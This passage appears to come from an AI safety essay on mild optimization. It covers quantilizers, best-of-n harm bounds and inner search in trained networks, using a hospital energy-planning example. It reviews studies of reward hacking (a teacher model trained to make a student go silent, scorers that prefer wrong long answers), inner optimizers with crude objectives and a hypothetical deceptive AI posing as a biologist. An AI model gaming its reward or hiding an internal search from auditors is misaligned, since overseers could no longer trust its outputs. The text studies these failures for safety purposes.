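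An auditor with some of the managers' own plans might still notice the change, because the sampler's typical draw would now score nearly five standard deviations above them. This check works only if the auditor's score is close to the one the inner search uses.

### Counting the inner search against the total

Yudkowsky would count the optimizing power of the inner search toward the system's total, along with that of any other such process inside the system or in its environment. A system whose total is too high would then not qualify as mild, even if it created the extra optimizer with little effort.

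This would work if the bits were available. If the sampler makes no plan more than 2^a times as likely as the managers do, and the loop multiplies that by at most 2^b, the combined ratio is at most 2^(a+b). To keep the rate of harm below 1%, the hospital can allow a factor of 100, or about 6.6 bits. Best-of-16 uses 4 of those bits, and the remaining 2.6 would allow the sampler to pick privately from about six plans.

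Measuring *a* is the hard part. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power* starts with a preference ordering over outcomes and a baseline that gives their probabilities without optimization. It finds the total baseline probability of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, then takes the base-two logarithm of 1 divided by that probability. A one-in-a-million outcome counts as about 20 bits. Yudkowsky concedes that exact values will be impossible to calculate for the vast majority of real problems.

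The hospital's auditor can't be sure which preference ordering to use, because nobody knows what the inner search selects for. If it selects for low meter readings and the auditor ranks plans by predicted savings, the auditor may record only a few bits of optimization when there were 20. The baseline is no easier to choose. Any readable plan would look highly optimized compared with random strings of letters, so the sensible comparison is with what managers would write. But a few thousand of their plans aren't enough to estimate how likely they were to write a plan that none of them ever wrote.

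Readers of the essay objected that the measure ignores the number of trials. It assigns the same number of bits to a sampler that has memorized an extreme plan and one that finds the plan by search. This is correct for the limit on harm, which depends only on the probabilities of the plans. The difference matters in a new building, where the memorized plan may be useless but the search can find another extreme one.

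Ranking outcomes also ignores how much better one is than another. Suppose three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4. A rule that always achieves 3 gets log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. A rule that achieves 0 half the time and 4 half the time gets 0.79 bits on average, although its average value is only 2. Scott Garrabrant has suggested instead measuring the smallest shift in probabilities, in KL divergence, that would produce an equally good average. This ranks the two rules correctly. But it ignores any part of a shift that wasn't needed to raise the average, which could include making a rare disaster more likely.

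The hospital would not need a general measure of optimization if it knew the sampler's rate of harm in the conditions where the sampler will operate, because it could put that rate directly into the bound. But to find the rate, the hospital would again face all the difficulties of testing a network that may behave differently outside the tests.

### Strong search on a narrow problem

An inner search isn't necessarily dangerous. If the sampler compares a million laundry timetables to find the one with the cheapest electricity, and none of them can hurt anyone, then choosing the best one does no harm. A test that only counts bits would reject this sampler needlessly.

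Several researchers hope to build on this. Dovetail's *Domain-limited optimization* hypothesizes that very powerful optimizers can be safe if they optimize only within a limited domain. A 2015 Future of Humanity Institute report proposed combining problem-solvers that are each superintelligent in their own domain into systems without the characteristics of risky agents. Eric Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute describes general intelligence as a collection of AI services, in which agents are one kind of product but are not necessary for progress. Hubinger and colleagues add that training on restricted tasks may make inner optimizers less likely to arise, which is another reason to favor such services.

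The reply is sound when the options are harmless, but strong search requires a strict standard. If harmful options score highest, keeping the chance of harm below 1 in 1,000 when selecting the best of a million options requires that at most one option in a billion be harmful. A domain can also be broader than it looks. If the laundry timetable also sets washing temperatures, the search will favor cold washes because they save energy, and the hospital may end up with undisinfected linen.

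For now, domain limits are also more a research direction than a method. Dovetail only speculates that systems theory could define this kind of optimization properly. The hospital's sampler is a language model that can write about any part of the building, so its domain isn't narrow.

### Fixed depth and long written reasoning

Another reply is that a network can't run enough steps in sequence for a serious search. A transformer, the design behind most language models, chooses each next word by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, so a network with 100 layers can carry out at most about 100 steps in sequence during one pass. It can compare some options in parallel, but it can't repeatedly try a plan, examine the result and revise.

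The theory gives this reply some support. Hubinger and colleagues expect limits on computing time to favor rules worked out during training over search at run time. They also offer the speculative conjecture that the shallowest possible circuit for a problem can't be an inner optimizer. But they also argue that if an inner optimizer does arise, a time limit favors one with a crude objective that is quick to compute, such as a low meter reading, over one that models everything the designers wanted. A depth limit also doesn't rule out extreme plans that training has already found.

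The limit on sequential steps mostly disappears when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Each word it writes becomes input for the next pass, so it can store a result and continue from there. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues expected the ability to save and recall information to favor inner optimizers. In 2019 they called networks that keep such information between episodes completely hypothetical, but assistants that save notes between conversations now have a simple version of this.

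A sampler that writes 50,000 words of reasoning could compare 1,000 plans at 50 words each. That is about 10 bits of selection. In the hospital example, this is enough for best-of-16 to return a harmful plan 80% of the time. The sampler could also develop its most promising ideas instead of listing plans at random, and so reach plans that a random list of 1,000 would almost never contain.

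## Evidence that trained networks carry out searches of their own

A sampler that internally compares a thousand plans would undermine the limit on harm from best-of-16. Researchers have examined the internals of several networks to see whether they search in this way. The clearest results come from networks that play Sokoban and chess. The results are weaker for language models, which the hospital would use.

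A strong chess move doesn't show how a network found it. The network may have learned a heuristic, such as attacking two pieces at once with a knight whenever possible, or it may work through later moves internally before it answers. A reasoning model, a language model trained to write out its thinking first, may compare the moves in readable text.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, also distinguish planning from search. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A search generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes, and selects the plan with the highest value, so a network can have a plan without having compared it with others. To show that a network has a plan, they train a probe, a very simple model that predicts future actions from the network's internal activity. They then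 edit that activity and check that the actions change to match, because the probe alone might be picking up information that the network never uses.

### A Sokoban player with no built-in planner

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network with 1.29 million parameters that had learned the game from rewards alone, without being given a planning routine or a model of the rules. Its three layers run three times before each move, allowing nine sequential layers of processing.

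Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on the same kind of network to predict which way the network would next push a box off each square. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues then edited the network's activity to make it take a longer route than it normally would. They tested this on two types of handmade levels, with 200 levels of each type. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using untrained probes.

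| Layer edited | Player took the longer path | Same, untrained probe | Player pushed a box the longer way | Same, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained probes gave very uneven results, so the 56.2% in the first row is weak evidence alone. The other results are hard to explain unless the network uses the routes. On harder, standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Their edits redirected a box as intended 49% of the time. The success rate was 82.5% when they tried every other direction and counted any success that didn't obviously ruin the level.

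The network also does better with more time. Six extra rounds of processing before the first move raised its success rate by 4.7%, largely by stopping it from pushing the first box too soon. Without the extra rounds, it often walks in circles at the start of a level, although every step reduces its reward. Forcing it to wait for six steps removed about 75% of these early circles, which suggests that most of them serve to gain processing time. Capping the computation per move would therefore not limit the computation per decision, because the network has learned to delay.

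Whether it searches is less clear. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't. They could not find a value attached to each plan, and the benefit of extra time didn't track the number of positions that a standard search algorithm would examine. A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the mechanism through the network's weights:

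1. The network marks squares next to boxes and targets with a direction of travel.
2. Repeated processing extends these marks into paths, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal spreads back along it and erases the last few steps.
4. Where two paths compete at a square, each suppresses the other until the slightly stronger one wins.

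The network represents the paths in 59 of its 96 channels. Erasing what those channels had stored from earlier steps cut the success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first and one soon suppressed the other. After the researchers cut the connections between the competing channels, both routes remained. Four separately trained copies of the network had the same mechanisms.

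Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers which act in an environment exist, and that this network is one. It builds alternatives and chooses between them, so it comes close to their earlier definition of search. The objective is harder to locate. Training penalizes every step, but the activity in the path channels doesn't record how long a path is. The network usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of a short path meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. An inspector who searched for a number representing path length would have found nothing, even though the network reliably favors short paths. This is a small example, in a working network, of the problem Demski raised about inspectors who look only for a list of candidates and a scoring step.

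Nobody has measured how strongly the network selects. Choosing among four directions at one square amounts to at most two bits of selection, but a route contains many such choices.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, normally combines a network with a hand-written tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the tree search. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

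The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook moves to h4 for checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its activity at h4 should matter before the knight has moved. To test this, the researchers ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied its activity at a single square and layer into a run on the original board. At the square the player moves to on the second move (h4 in this puzzle), the average effect in layer 10 was enough to lower the chance of the right move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares with no special role was, on average, only enough to lower it from 50% to 37%.

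They also found a component that carries information from the later square back to the earlier one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, was enough to lower a 50% chance to 18% or less. A probe identified the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

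These results show that the network uses information about a later move in hard positions. Jenner and colleagues point out that they followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. They also chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely, and many involved sacrifices, on which their results were strongest. The network had also learned from the results of an earlier engine's tree search, which encourages look-ahead unusually directly. The hospital's sampler learned from managers who had themselves compared plans, which encourages look-ahead in a similar but milder way.

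Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether a network compares alternative lines of play, using 609 puzzles in which it gave two good first moves about equal chances. Disrupting the network's activity at the square of a later move in one line often made it favor the other line, as would be expected if it were comparing the two. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though the signal there was weak. The mechanisms depended on the pattern of squares involved and whether checkmate was near. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't definitively separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

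Even where look-ahead works, it may not decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer had the right move but the final output did not. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar patterns on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, so the look-ahead was still working. About 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the right move with a quiet one. When the researchers edited layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

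The training objective doesn't explain this caution, because the tree search that supplied the training targets would have put an average of 93% of its weight on the right move in these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues attribute the override to a preference for safe play that makes sense in ordinary positions and carries over to positions where it is wrong.

This complicates certifying mildness by either inspection or testing. An inspector who finds a search inside the hospital's sampler can't assume that the search determines which plan the sampler writes. Nor can a tester rule out a search because all the plans are cautious. The sampler might find the ventilation plan internally and then override it because it tends to write what managers write. In the chess network, one edit to one layer undid most of the overrides. A small amount of further training might do the same to a sampler, although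 nobody has shown this for energy plans.

### Transformers that fit a model to the prompt

Some of the earliest claims of optimization inside transformers concern learning from examples in a prompt. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proposed in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) that a transformer can run gradient descent as it reads the prompt. Gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that reduces its error.

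The arithmetic for a tiny case shows why this is possible. Suppose a prompt pairs the input 1 with the answer 2 and the input 2 with the answer 4, then asks about the input 3. Take a model that predicts w times the input, with w starting at 0. One step of gradient descent on half the total squared error, with a step size of 0.2, gives

w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2,

so the prediction for 3 is 6. A simplified attention layer can reach the same answer without ever writing down w. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input, uses the results to weight the earlier answers, and adds them up:

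0.2 × [(3 × 1) × 2 + (3 × 2) × 4] = 6.

One such layer can perform one step of gradient descent, and von Oswald and colleagues report finding this construction in trained transformers. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), they extended the idea to predicting the next item in a sequence. They hypothesized that training produces an algorithm that builds a temporary model of the sequence so far, improves it by reducing an internal error, and predicts from it.

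The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) considered the evidence for this kind of optimization overwhelming in simple learning tasks but found very little research on complex ones. It also called for better ways to distinguish such optimization from other ways of learning from a prompt.

These results matter less for mildness than the name "mesa-optimization" suggests, because the algorithm searches for parameters that fit the examples, whereas a dangerous sampler would search for plans with extreme effects. If the hospital put ten old plans and their savings into the prompt, such an algorithm might help the sampler predict the savings of an eleventh, but the sampler would need something more to search for the plan that saves the most. Taufeeque and colleagues similarly write that fitting a regression in this way isn't agentic behavior.

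### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

The best-known evidence of planning in a commercial language model comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave a first line ending in "grab it" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024. The model's second line ended in "rabbit". A model that writes one word at a time could have produced this rhyme without planning, by looking for one only when it reached the last word.

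The researchers built a substitute for parts of the model out of features, which are units that people can label more easily, and used it to trace where "rabbit" came from. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed those features in the original model and added one for "green", the likely last word changed, but only if they made the edit at the line break.

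Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, their tools may have missed the planning, or the model may sometimes improvise. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from those successes. These results show that the model sometimes plans a rhyme, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how often.

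Later studies found that models differ. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that editing the line break can change the rhyme in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that editing rhyme features changed the rhyme in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The edits also altered some of the words leading up to the rhyme, but the study found no strong sign that these models shape the whole line to suit the planned word.

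Researchers disagree partly because some define a plan more strictly than others. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places in a model where a probe can read the coming rhyme from places where replacing the internal activity changes that rhyme. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which the representation of the future word must influence all the words leading up to it. A model could pass the probe test and fail the other two.

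None of this amounts to a strong search. If the model compares "rabbit" with "habit" and picks one, that choice provides about one bit of selection. Narrowing a whole vocabulary to two rhymes takes more selection, but a learned association between sounds and words could do that without comparing candidates.

### Search in written reasoning

Reasoning models can search much further because they can write their options down. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) turned language models' written reasoning in a game into trees of the moves they had considered. It then fitted several models of decision-making, including one that ignored the tree, to see which parts of a tree best predicted the next move. The language models did not act on the deeper parts of their search. Counting the options in written reasoning can therefore overstate how much selection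 took place, so an auditor who finds 1,000 plans in the sampler's reasoning shouldn't automatically record ten bits of selection.

Taufeeque and colleagues note that longer reasoning generally improves results in some language models. Their Sokoban network also benefited from extra rounds, but its success rate fell slightly when it had more than 16. In simple zigzag levels, a modified version solved every grid up to 15 squares wide and failed on every larger one, no matter how long it had to think. The network is tiny, so these results are weak evidence of how far a current reasoning model would improve.

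An auditor could use the improvement itself to put a lower limit on the selection inside one sample. The hospital would have its sampler write plans with and without reasoning, and record how often a plan written with reasoning outscores one written without. Call that share W. Suppose reasoning makes no plan more than t times as likely. The highest possible W then comes from drawing plans only from the top 1/t of those written without reasoning, as a quantilizer does. Ignoring ties, such a draw wins with probability 1 − 1/(2t), so

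t ≥ 1/(2 × (1 − W)).

| Share of comparisons won with reasoning | Density ratio of at least | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 5 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 50 | 5.6 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 9.0 |

If the hospital had measured its 1 in 10,000 rate of harm on plans sampled without reasoning, a 99% win rate would mean that reasoning might have raised that rate by a factor of at least 50. Best-of-16 could multiply it by 16 again, so the hospital could not claim a limit below 8% without testing plans sampled with reasoning. The calculation treats every kind of improvement, including better arithmetic, as selection, which is appropriate for a limit on harm.

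A low win rate, W, is not reassuring. If reasoning raised the chance of the ventilation plan from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 and changed nothing else, W would rise by less than one percentage point. The model may also already search internally when it writes plans without reasoning, and this comparison would miss that.

### Whether a search carries over to new tasks

An internal search would be most dangerous if it pursued the same objective in every task and in new surroundings. The Sokoban results show some transfer within the game. After Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the part of the network that only worked on 10-by-10 grids, the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. In the 2025 work, making the path-extending connections 1.4 times as strong let the network solve a 40-by-40 level. Researchers had to modify the network in both cases, and the task was still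 to push boxes onto targets.

Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in an agent trained on a small version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban player with a different network design. These results suggest that training can produce planners in more than one setting, but they don't show a single planner moving between settings. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

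The gap is wider for language models, since the planned rhyme affects one line of verse and a model fitted to a prompt is fitted to whatever examples the prompt contains. Taufeeque and colleagues say it is unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal at all. To settle this for the hospital's sampler, researchers would have to find the internal activity that favors one plan over another, edit it while the sampler handles requests about lighting, and see whether the same edit changes its plans for laundry and ventilation. If it did, a single objective might be guiding all three. If each topic needed a different edit, the sampler could still be searching, but with separate objectives that the hospital would have to find and test one by one.

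## Whether the learned sampler and scorer can be trusted

A sampler can be dangerous without searching for anything. The hospital's limit of 0.16% is calculated from the rate at which managers write harmful plans, about 1 in 10,000, on the assumption that the sampler writes them no more often. Training gives only weak support for this assumption, because the training data contain examples of what managers write and very little information about what they would never write.

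### What imitation leaves open

A language model learns to imitate people by giving high probability to the text they wrote. This training in effect minimizes a KL divergence averaged over the managers' own plans, so a plan that no manager would write barely affects it. Suppose no manager would propose wiring the laundry around the meter, but the sampler proposes it once in 1,000 draws and otherwise matches the managers exactly. The divergence is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats, which looks like almost perfect imitation, yet best-of-16 could still return the plan on 1.6% of requests.

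Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that limiting how far a system moves from an imitator of people doesn't limit how far it moves from the people. They study reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system to earn rewards, in the common setup where a KL limit or penalty keeps the system close to the imitator. Even if the system and the people are both within an arbitrarily small KL divergence of the imitator, the system's divergence from the people can be infinite.

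### Why unfamiliar situations loosen the limit

The paper's main theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian imitator. It gives every computer program that could predict people's actions a starting weight, which halves with each extra bit of program length. Programs that predict well gain weight as data arrive, and the imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. No computer could run this method in full, but it is a standard model of prediction.

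Now suppose a system maximizes a flawed score while staying close to the imitator. The theorem says that once a simple event happens for the first time, some nearly optimal strategy for the score has only a small KL divergence from the imitator. The proof has five steps:

1. Take any program that predicts the people.
2. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until the event happens, then switches to a nearly optimal strategy for the score.
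3. The variant is longer by at most Δ bits, which describe the event, the score, a number that sets how close to optimal the strategy must be, and some fixed code for the search. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
4. Until the event happens, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
5. When the event happens, the variants together have at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the optimizing strategy gives it, and the strategy's KL divergence from the imitator is at most Δ bits.

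Δ doesn't depend on the people's behavior, so the result holds even if they would never act this way. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The passage of time is enough to produce such events, since the millionth time step is easy to describe and has never happened before. A system could imitate people until then and use its whole KL allowance afterward.

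Cohen and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars face this problem in practice, because new road conditions keep turning up even with enormous datasets. For the hospital, the new event might be the first request from a building where everything can be controlled remotely. "Put every system on standby overnight" is a very short plan with a very high predicted saving. Managers would never write it, but their old plans contain little evidence about what they would write for such a building.

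### A teacher who learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, the base version of Mixtral 8x7B, which only predicts text. The model played a student in a written conversation. A second copy, which they trained with RL, played the teacher. For each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

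The researchers first tried the usual constant penalty on per-token KL divergence. A penalty light enough to let the teacher learn had no effect once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, and a heavier one stopped it from learning at all. They then built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained teachers with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

The teachers learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silent exchanges are so short that many fit into one conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges. It used most of its budget early to establish the pattern of silence, after which the base model itself would predict more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher used almost its whole budget on the pattern but could not fully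 enforce it.

GPT-3.5-turbo then judged pairs of conversations.

| Comparison | Less optimized teacher judged better | Less optimized teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Doubling the length of the conversations without changing the total budget halved the average KL divergence per token. Silence was about as frequent as in the shorter conversations with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. A small divergence per token therefore gives little assurance about behavior in a long task.

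The experiment was small, with three teachers at 20 nats and four at 10, and the researchers discarded one of the four because it had not learned to earn much reward. They point out that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment doesn't confirm the theorem's claim that high-reward strategies tend to be simple. It does show RL finding a simple behavior that the base model had not ruled out and making it the norm.

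Cohen and colleagues relied on judgment to assess whether the base model makes silence more likely than real teachers do. They reason that a 10-nat budget would roughly suffice to reach behavior found in 1 of 22,000 conversations, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000. They doubt that even that share of the training conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, but they did not count.

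### How much of this applies to best-of-n

Best-of-16 selects far less strongly than these teachers did. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is at most 1.84 nats. To reach 10 nats, a quantilizer would have to sample from the top 1/22,000 of that distribution, and best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000.

With a budget of 10 nats, a KL limit hardly protects against rare disasters at all. Take an outcome that the base model produces once in a billion tries. A system can produce it half the time with a KL divergence of

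0.5 × ln(0.5/10⁻⁹) + 0.5 × ln 0.5 ≈ 9.7 nats,

which is within a 10-nat budget. If the density ratio could not exceed e¹⁰, the same outcome would occur at most once in about 45,000 tries.

The theorem still holds if density ratio replaces KL divergence, because the last step of the proof limits the ratio for every course of action. But the strength of the result depends on Δ. If the switch to optimizing takes 100 bits to describe, the theorem guarantees the optimizing strategy only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the imitator's weight, which is still negligible when multiplied by 16. A system with a budget of 70 nats over its lifetime could adopt the strategy outright. Cohen and colleagues expect the fixed part of Δ to be small, but nobody knows what Δ would be for a trained network.

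A loop that looks mild can still reach the range of KL divergence covered by the experiment if it selects at every step. Choosing the best of four gives a KL divergence of up to 0.64 nats, so doing it at each of 50 steps can give a total of up to 32 nats, which is more than either teacher's divergence.

The problem with the base distribution applies to every loop. Mild selection multiplies the sampler's mistakes by a known factor but doesn't remove them. If the sampler writes the standby plan once in 1,000 draws for an unfamiliar building, best-of-16 can return it 1.6% of the time, although the managers would never write it.

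### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator, which two of them had developed earlier with Neel Nanda. It keeps a set of the most credible programs and gives each action the lowest probability that any program in the set gives it. Suppose that the set contains two programs:

| | LED lamps | Night laundry | Everything on standby | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
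| Program 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% | – |
| Program 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% | – |
| Equal average of the two | 65% | 30% | 5% | – |
| Lowest of the two | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% |

The lowest probabilities add up to only 90%. The imitator spends the other 10% asking a person what to do.

If the set includes the program that correctly describes the people, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they do, so it gives zero probability to any action that has zero probability for them. The same inequality would restore the hospital's guarantee, because best-of-16 could return a harmful plan at most 16 times as often as a manager would write one. Cohen and colleagues show that the correct program stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ if the set's entry threshold is below δ times that program's starting weight.

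That condition makes the method demanding, because a long program has a tiny starting weight and the threshold must be tiny too. A lower threshold makes the set larger, and a larger set contains more disagreement, which leads to more questions. The earlier work proved that the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking is finite, so the probability of asking eventually becomes small. But the total number of questions could still grow without limit, and the hospital would need somebody available to answer them.

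Nobody can run the method yet. Several networks trained separately might stand in for the set of programs, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. They also acknowledge that keeping a system's behavior close to people's could limit how far it can surpass them.

### Asking for very capable work

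The managers' record is also no longer a guide if the hospital asks for better plans than managers write. Adam Jermyn's essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a quantilizer whose base distribution is a language model prompted with a description of a good person who wants to do the task. A single sample is about as safe and as useful as a random good person, who is unlikely to take over the world but also unlikely to solve quantum chemistry.

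If the user asks the model to write as an extremely capable person, it might write as a biologist who invents something very beneficial that also makes engineered pandemics more likely. Drawing many samples and keeping the best selects for even greater capability. The result might be what that biologist would write on the best day of their life, the work of a biologist more capable than any alive, or the work of a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. Jermyn concludes that quantilizing a model adds about as much danger as power, and that each small gain takes many samples.

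A certificate for best-of-n sampling has to fix the prompt as well as n. Selection multiplies the sampler's rate of harm by at most n, but a new prompt replaces the base distribution and so can change that rate. If asking for "the world's best energy engineer" raised the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, the upper bound for best-of-16 would rise from 0.16% to 3.2%, with no change to the selection procedure.

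One reader replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that aren't generative models, provided the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. The reader said they were never meant to make a generative model safer. The reader was less concerned about the trade-off from filtering than about the chance that the training distribution was unsafe to begin with, a concern that Cohen and colleagues' result supports. The reader accepts Jermyn's comparison but still sees a use for quantilizers.

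Another reader objected that the guarantee fails if an action's hidden harm has no upper limit, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist. Taylor's theorem requires a limit only on the average harm under the base distribution. But if a single plan could do unlimited damage, nobody could establish that average from a sample of ordinary plans. The hospital's narrower claim avoids this problem because it concerns how often harmful plans occur, not how bad they are.

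A third suggestion was to keep asking for the work of a "pretty good" biologist while feeding the model's outputs back into its training, so that the standard for "pretty good" gradually rises. Jermyn thought this might avoid a sudden switch to imitating a deceptive AI, but found it plausible that the model could still move gradually from imitating an ordinary person to being very dangerous.

### A sampler that has already learned from rewards

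So far we have assumed that the sampler only imitates. Developers now usually train language models further with RL, so a hospital that buys one starts from a distribution that the developer has already optimized.

For RL with a KL penalty, the best possible result has a simple form, which Beirami and colleagues give as the starting point for their work. The new probability of each output is proportional to

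old probability × e^(reward/β),

where β is the price of KL divergence. Suppose β is 0.1 and a harmful plan earns one point more reward than the rest, which all earn about the same. Training then makes the harmful plan about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely. A plan that the imitator wrote once in 100 million draws now appears about once in 4,500, and best-of-16 can raise that to 0.35%. The loop contributes 4 bits of selection, while the earlier training contributed more than 14.

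Actual training only approximates this formula, and the reward may penalize harmful plans instead of favoring them, as in RL for safety, which could make the sampler much safer than the managers. In either case, the managers' rate of 1 in 10,000 is no longer evidence about the sampler, and the hospital has to test the trained model to measure its own rate.

RL can also narrow the range of options a loop selects from. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, compared training with a small KL penalty and with none. Without the penalty, the model's outputs became much less varied. If 16 draws from such a sampler are nearly the same plan, best-of-16 selection makes almost no difference.

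In the same comparison, offline test scores predicted success in live tasks better for models trained with the penalty than for models trained without it. Staying near a known distribution may therefore make test results more trustworthy, even if it can't guarantee safety.

### What stronger selection does to a learned scorer

A bad scorer can't break best-of-16's limit on harm, but it can stop selection from improving the plans. Gao and colleagues found that true quality rises and then falls as selection gets stronger, including in best-of-n as n grows. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained weaker scorers on its preferences.

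In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain the rise and fall as a winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. They prove that, as n increases, the average true value of best-of-n's output can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

A simple example shows how few errors are enough. Suppose a plan's true value equals its rank on a scale from 0 to 1, except that the plans with the very highest scores are worthless. If the scorer is right about a share c of plans, the average true value under best-of-n is

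n/(n + 1) × c^(n+1).

| Share of plans at the top that are worthless | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

When the scorer rates 95% of plans correctly, best-of-16 does worse than no selection. The n at which selection starts to do damage depends on how many plans are overrated, so a small n is not necessarily mild with respect to the scorer's errors.

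Khalaf and colleagues use the single turning point to find the best n, or to set how strongly a softer rule favors high scores. The method needs true ratings for a sample of outputs. For the hospital, a few hundred expert ratings could show the n at which average quality peaks. But the rated sample would almost certainly include no plan with a 1-in-10,000 harm, so choosing n this way would provide no evidence about rare disasters.

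Newer experiments show how far quality can fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* used a small Llama model from 2024 to answer test questions and a learned scorer to choose among up to 512 answers. The researchers trained a second network to predict the scorer's internal features on ordinary answers. A large prediction error indicates an unfamiliar answer, so the researchers subtracted the error from the score.

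| Test | Accuracy at the best n, scorer alone | At n = 512, scorer alone | At n = 512, scorer with penalty | At n = 512, penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the two harder tests, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the scorer worked best. The scorer tended to give higher scores to long answers with many steps, and it rated one such answer, which was wrong, above 99.8% of all responses. That answer also didn't follow the required format, so formatting may explain part of the fall in accuracy. Preferring familiar answers helps only if those answers are good, which again depends on the base distribution.

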